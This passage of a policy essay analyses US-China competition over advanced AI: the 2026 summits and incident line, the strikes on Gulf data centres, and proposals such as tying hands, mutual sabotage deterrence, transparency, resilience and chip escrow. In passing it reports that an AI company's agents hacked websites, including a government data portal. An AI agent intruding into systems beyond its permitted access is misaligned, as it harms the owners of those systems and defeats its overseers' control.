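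They may still be able to use it. China has concentrated on cheap, downloadable models that are nearly as good as the best, and Rhodium Group sees China as the default supplier of AI infrastructure to many developing countries that want to industrialise. In Drexler's model, even a small share of a vast gain is enough to make peace attractive. But a country that relies on one supplier may have to worry about being cut off, even through no fault of its own. The November rule restricted chips for Malaysia and Brazil, although Washington's target was China.

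### Race language and talks

American leaders describe AI as a contest with one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that the country is "leading China, and all others", and an August 2026 statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

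China's aims are less clear. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide Chinese AI researchers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If CNAS is right, the race is partly an American idea, and the two governments may be competing for different things. That would make friendly competition easier. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly, because they would have more to learn about where AGI might lead.

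CNAS's recommendations show how hard it is to separate rivalry from cooperation. It wants the United States to open diplomatic channels on AI with China, but it also wants officials to rehearse when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. A Chinese planner could read the last two recommendations as confirmation that the leading state might attack, as Burdette and Demelash expected.

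The two governments have nevertheless been talking. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for discussing AI. In September they agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to create a separate line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term for all AI, so the regular dialogue, named the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is not specifically about superintelligence.

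On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the broader and vaguer Chinese account in Global Times, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The presidents expected to meet a fourth time in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

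An incident line between the US and China could prevent some misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was a deliberate attack. But the two governments have not yet said what counts as an incident or who will answer at each end, and the line would only help if China believed what the Americans told it.

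None of this deals with the commitment problem. A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions doesn't limit how capable either side's AI becomes or what the side that is ahead does with it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump felt freer to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. That fits the view that a secure lead makes a state more relaxed, though the United States imposed new chip controls in the same week as the friendly meeting.

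### Attacks on data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On 1 March two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed all three incidents. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises on data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

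Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was deliberate and meant to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that American forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any of that work. The drone in Bahrain landed near the building rather than on it, so the attack may have been less deliberate than Iran claimed.

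The damage lasted longer than early reports suggested. In September, more than 130 computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored only five in each place, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A second site in Bahrain had been damaged in April. Amazon later said it had no ways left to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not already moved, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

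These attacks were part of a war with causes other than AI, though they are sometimes cited as the start of wars over AI. Iran was not competing to build AGI, was already under attack, and attacked ordinary cloud centres rather than those where companies train the most advanced models. It also fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates, so data centres were a very small share of its targets. The attacks are good evidence that states at war will hit computing infrastructure they think helps the enemy, but poor evidence that a state at peace would start a war to do so.

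It does bear on whether sabotage could work. Delaney's argument about superintelligence works only if attacks can delay American AI by at least six months, and a handful of drones put these sites mostly out of action for longer than that. Winter-Levy calls data centres soft targets because they are large, appear on public maps and depend on exposed cooling equipment. But closing a few buildings is much easier than delaying a whole country's AI development. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, though only some of them matter for advanced AI. Amazon's customers could also move their work elsewhere within days if they had copies of their data.

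The largest new sites would be harder to replace. Each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, so the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would put about $250 billion of buildings and equipment within 200 miles of Iran. The Emirates are considering spreading the campus across the country, as Burdette and Demelash recommended. An attacker would then gain less from any one strike.

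Investors have been cautious but have not left. Work has continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, and Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in the region's technology by 2030. OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus as of that month. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government or company in the region that gave money, land or energy to AI firms that Iran accuses of helping its enemies. AI may make the Gulf states richer and tie them more closely to the United States, as they had hoped, but those ties have also made their data centres targets in a war that other countries started.

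## Proposals for making a lead less threatening

The talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026 did not settle what either country would do with a commanding lead in AI. A rival would have less reason to attack if it believed the leader's promise to leave it alone and share the gains. Researchers have suggested ways to make such a promise credible, and ways to keep the peace if rivals don't believe it.

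### Promises that are costly to break

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They call this strategy restraint and recommend that the United States consider it out of self-interest, because a preventive war would probably be extremely damaging to the country even if it won.

One method is tying hands, which means making a promise that would be damaging to break. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, so that voters and allies would hold any breach against the government. In an invented example, each side would lose 20 from a preventive war, and the rival would lose 100 from American domination. An aggressive American government would value domination at 50, and a restrained one would not value it at all. If the government would lose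 more than 50 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive one would keep it. The rival could then stay at peace without knowing which kind of government it faced.

Ordinary political penalties are probably too small to hold a leading state to its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest argue that some deterrent would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant could be less attractive than peacefully outgrowing other states, but they don't think it would be enough on its own.

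A government could also accept a sunk cost, which it pays at once and can't recover whatever it does later. Sunk costs can show that a state is serious about fighting, but they are a poor sign of restraint. In the example, a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a preventive war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain 50 from domination afterward. It could therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept.

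Penalties that seem large today may also seem small later. A penalty equal to 10% of American output today would equal only 1% after tenfold growth, and domination might be more valuable by then. A state's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and because great power may change the people who hold it. In the example, the rival does better to attack if it sees more than a 20% chance (20 ÷ 100) that a restrained government will have turned aggressive by the time it gains the advantage.

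The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ran into both problems. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to retaliation by the other. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, as its terms allowed. His aims differed from those of President Nixon, who had signed it, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. But the treaty had lasted 30 years, and a promise about AI might need to last only a few if the rival expected to catch up by then.

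### Why a rival's doubts help

Restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure how much it has to fear. A rival certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would stay at peace only if it thought the chance of abuse was below 20%. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it first. The combined chance is 36%, so the rival would stay at peace if it thought the chance that the United States would abuse the advantage was below about 56% (20 ÷ 36). Measures that lowered its estimate from 70% to 50% would be enough to prevent an attack, even though it would still think abuse quite likely.

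Patell and Guest hope that several modest measures could work together. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave, and Congress could demand more say over a first strike.

Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours.

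Some of these measures could alarm the rival instead. If the Pentagon announced that it would use weapons developed with AI only in response to aggression, other governments might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Measures that are enough while a decisive advantage seems speculative could also fail if AI improves and the rival comes to expect one.

### Removing the ability to dominate

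Other states would not need to trust a leading state if it were unable to dominate them. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to design first-strike weapons for anyone. Developers can't yet train systems to refuse reliably, and someone with a full copy of a model can often undo this training cheaply. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction, and that the restricted systems would not help build unrestricted successors. Even an AI that worked only on physics might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

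The United States could also limit its weapons. In 1986, Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use in attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the American arsenal. Each side would also have reason to fool the constraints, either to unlock its own weapons for an attack or to keep the other side's locked.

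A simpler constraint would disable a missile when it entered the rival's airspace, since the missile would only need to track its own location. But this would also prevent retaliation against that rival, so a nuclear power could hardly apply the constraint to its whole arsenal.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on fear of sabotage instead of trust in the leader. A rival has reason to stop a state's bid for superintelligence whether that state would control the result or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Delaney gave it about a 25% chance of working. To make it safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make those data centres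 more transparent.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that a government that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that suffers it, so it might as well continue. If winning the race is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing that, racing is still worth 20 on average, while giving up is worth nothing.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government from racing depends on what that government gains by holding back. If slow, joint development were worth 40 to each side, racing would be worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage were below 60%. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the threat would be useful even against a determined government, because that government would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less dangerous methods if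 rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones.

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Delaney argue that sabotage lacks the near-certain retaliation and clearly identifiable attacker that made nuclear threats effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage needs neither, because it is meant to disable the project, which an anonymous attack can do.

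They also offer a red line, which is crossed when a large number of AI systems develop their successors without human help. Delaney considers even this fuzzy, because AI can take over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja respond, as he does, that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But the gradual automation of research is less obvious than a blackout caused by a cyberattack.

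Rivals might not notice the automation. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as hardware. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less computing power than leading American models. A government might also mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when the rival was only preparing a national cloud service.

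Even good spies would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose they recognise 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If one project in 100 is dangerous, about 85% of their alarms will be false. A government that waited for better evidence would act on fewer false alarms, but it might miss its chance to stop a real breakthrough. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that once a state reached superintelligence, it could block an attack.

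The three RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks the mutual sabotage proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on states knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation, but mutual sabotage requires them to keep threatening to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had a doctrine for it. If so, clear warnings and small early steps should make war less likely. This reply is good for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, but weaker for missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but unlike China or the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

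### When openness reassures

Mutual sabotage would be safer if governments could see what their rivals were doing. The best statistical evidence that such openness prevents conflict comes from satellites. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that serious military disputes were less likely when the potential attacker, the potential target or both had reconnaissance satellites. They expected this because better information makes it harder for both sides to be overconfident about a war, and because a state that can watch its rival's forces is harder to surprise.

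The states with these satellites were mostly rich and powerful, so other advantages could explain some of the effect. Satellites are also better suited to monitoring armies than to monitoring AI, since they can't detect software.

More information can also make a state more afraid. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, which reassured Washington. That October a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

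Openness about AI could have the same effect. The uncertain rival in the earlier example saw a 36% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and could tolerate a 56% chance that it would abuse one. If inspections raised the rival's estimate of the first chance to 90%, it could tolerate only a 22% chance of abuse. Openness helps most when a state's fears are exaggerated. A state whose fears are accurate also needs some assurance about what the leading state will do.

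Inspection could also reveal valuable secrets. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to overtake it, so laboratories have a reason to hide their work from both. Delaney suggests that people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race might not want the strictest security at American AI companies, because China would then know less about their work. But weaker security would also let terrorists or criminals steal dangerous systems, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to prevent.

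### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to withstand the arrival of AGI wherever it happens first. Their "rideout" strategy draws on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against its adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons. An attack would then achieve less, and falling behind for a while would be less dangerous.

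In the example, the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated, so it attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance of that happening. If better defences cut the loss to 40, it would attack only if the chance exceeded 50%. The rival would therefore need good defences of its own to feel safe. American resilience alone might discourage China from attacking, but it would not protect China from an American lead.

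Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, avoid falling decisively behind, and harden and disperse its data centres. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no state would suddenly gain complete superiority. If he is right, governments will have time to adapt, and most of the danger will come from separate incidents such as AI-assisted terrorism.

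Mazarr's strategy is less reassuring if an intelligence explosion is possible. Resilience can protect data centres, but it can't ensure that a country keeps up with a rival whose AI suddenly starts improving much faster. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected such a jump might be tempted to attack, and he hopes that promises and better defences would limit the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja warned in 2025 that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. Hardening a site protects it from a reckless attacker, but it also protects a leading state that intends to dominate the others. A rival might strike before the hardening was finished, as Israel struck the Osirak reactor before it was running. Spreading computers across many known sites would probably alarm rivals less than hiding them, because inspectors could still count them. Mazarr's list of defences includes concealment, which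 would make it harder for the United States to offer the transparency he also wants.

### A coalition that leads and then shares

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined the two claims about AI and war in a single plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He had in mind AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in this AI by moving fast, securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would become militarily superior and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Its adversaries would eventually be isolated, and would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

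The plan uses concentrated power to deliver abundance. The offer might be attractive because, by Drexler's calculation, even a small share of a vastly larger total would leave a country far richer than it is now. A coalition might also be easier to trust than one state. The United States would depend on its partners for chips and chipmaking machines, so they could object if it tried to dominate others. But this protection would disappear if AI let the United States make everything at home.

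The coalition's growth shifts power against an adversary, which would face the combined strength of many countries, some of them denying it chips, long before it received any benefits. This is the dangerous period in Powell's model. Amodei's plan also does not guarantee that the offer will still stand once the coalition no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

The leaders of an authoritarian state might also find the terms unacceptable. Amodei wanted the coalition to promote democracy, and they might refuse to give up their own power to make their people richer. The coalition could try to reassure them by promising to share medicine and energy without demanding political change. That would help keep the peace, but the coalition would have to give up one of its main aims.

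Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The programme spread useful knowledge, but it also shows the risk of sharing a technology with military uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

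In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead and to deny China advanced chips. He put more emphasis on the danger that democratic governments would misuse AI themselves. He wanted to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens, and urged great caution about fully autonomous weapons. These limits could help prevent power from concentrating within a government, but would do less to reassure a foreign rival.

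Amodei also doubted that nuclear weapons could be relied on to deter a state with far more powerful AI. This strengthens his case for keeping democracies ahead, but a Chinese official who agreed with him would have the same reason to fear an American lead. He runs a company that would probably benefit if democracies raced ahead, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Making a share enforceable

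A promise to share the gains from AI has the same weakness as a promise not to dominate. The leader could stop sharing once it was strong enough. To prevent this, other countries would need to hold something valuable that the leader would lose by breaking its word.

Patell and Guest suggest putting American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds property until the others have kept an agreement. It could also support a promise to share benefits, if the host had the right to seize the chips when payments stopped.

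The chips would have to stay abroad indefinitely, or an aggressive government could wait until it got them back and then break its promise. They would also have to stay valuable. If the United States put 20% of the world's AI computing power abroad and added nothing, while the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that share would fall below 2% in two years. The agreement would therefore need to cover a share of all new chips. Patell and Guest also mention historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant.

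The most obvious objection is that a state able to dominate its rival might also be able to retake its property by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike two countries at once. This would be harder, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive advantage. They also doubt that any American government would currently agree to an arrangement that limited its sovereignty so much.

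A rival could protect its share better if it received the means to produce wealth instead of regular payments. The leader can cut off payments or online access to its AI at any time, but it can't easily take back copies of its models, or factories and power stations on the rival's soil. These would also make the rival stronger, so the leader would give up part of its lead. In the race model of Abraham and colleagues, a bigger prize for second place made mutual restraint easier, which suggests that a calmer race could make up for this loss.

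The leading country could start by sharing things that add little to military strength, such as medicines, crop varieties and designs for cheaper power stations. These would be hard to take back and would show people in other countries that they gained from the leader's progress. They would also give other governments more to lose from a war, though they would not stop those governments from fearing domination.

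Part of a chip escrow could come about for commercial reasons. Under the American rule of November 2026, companies headquartered in the United States can still send advanced chips to Malaysia and Brazil without a licence. But chips in a foreign data centre restrain the United States only if the host government is willing to seize them and China believes it would.
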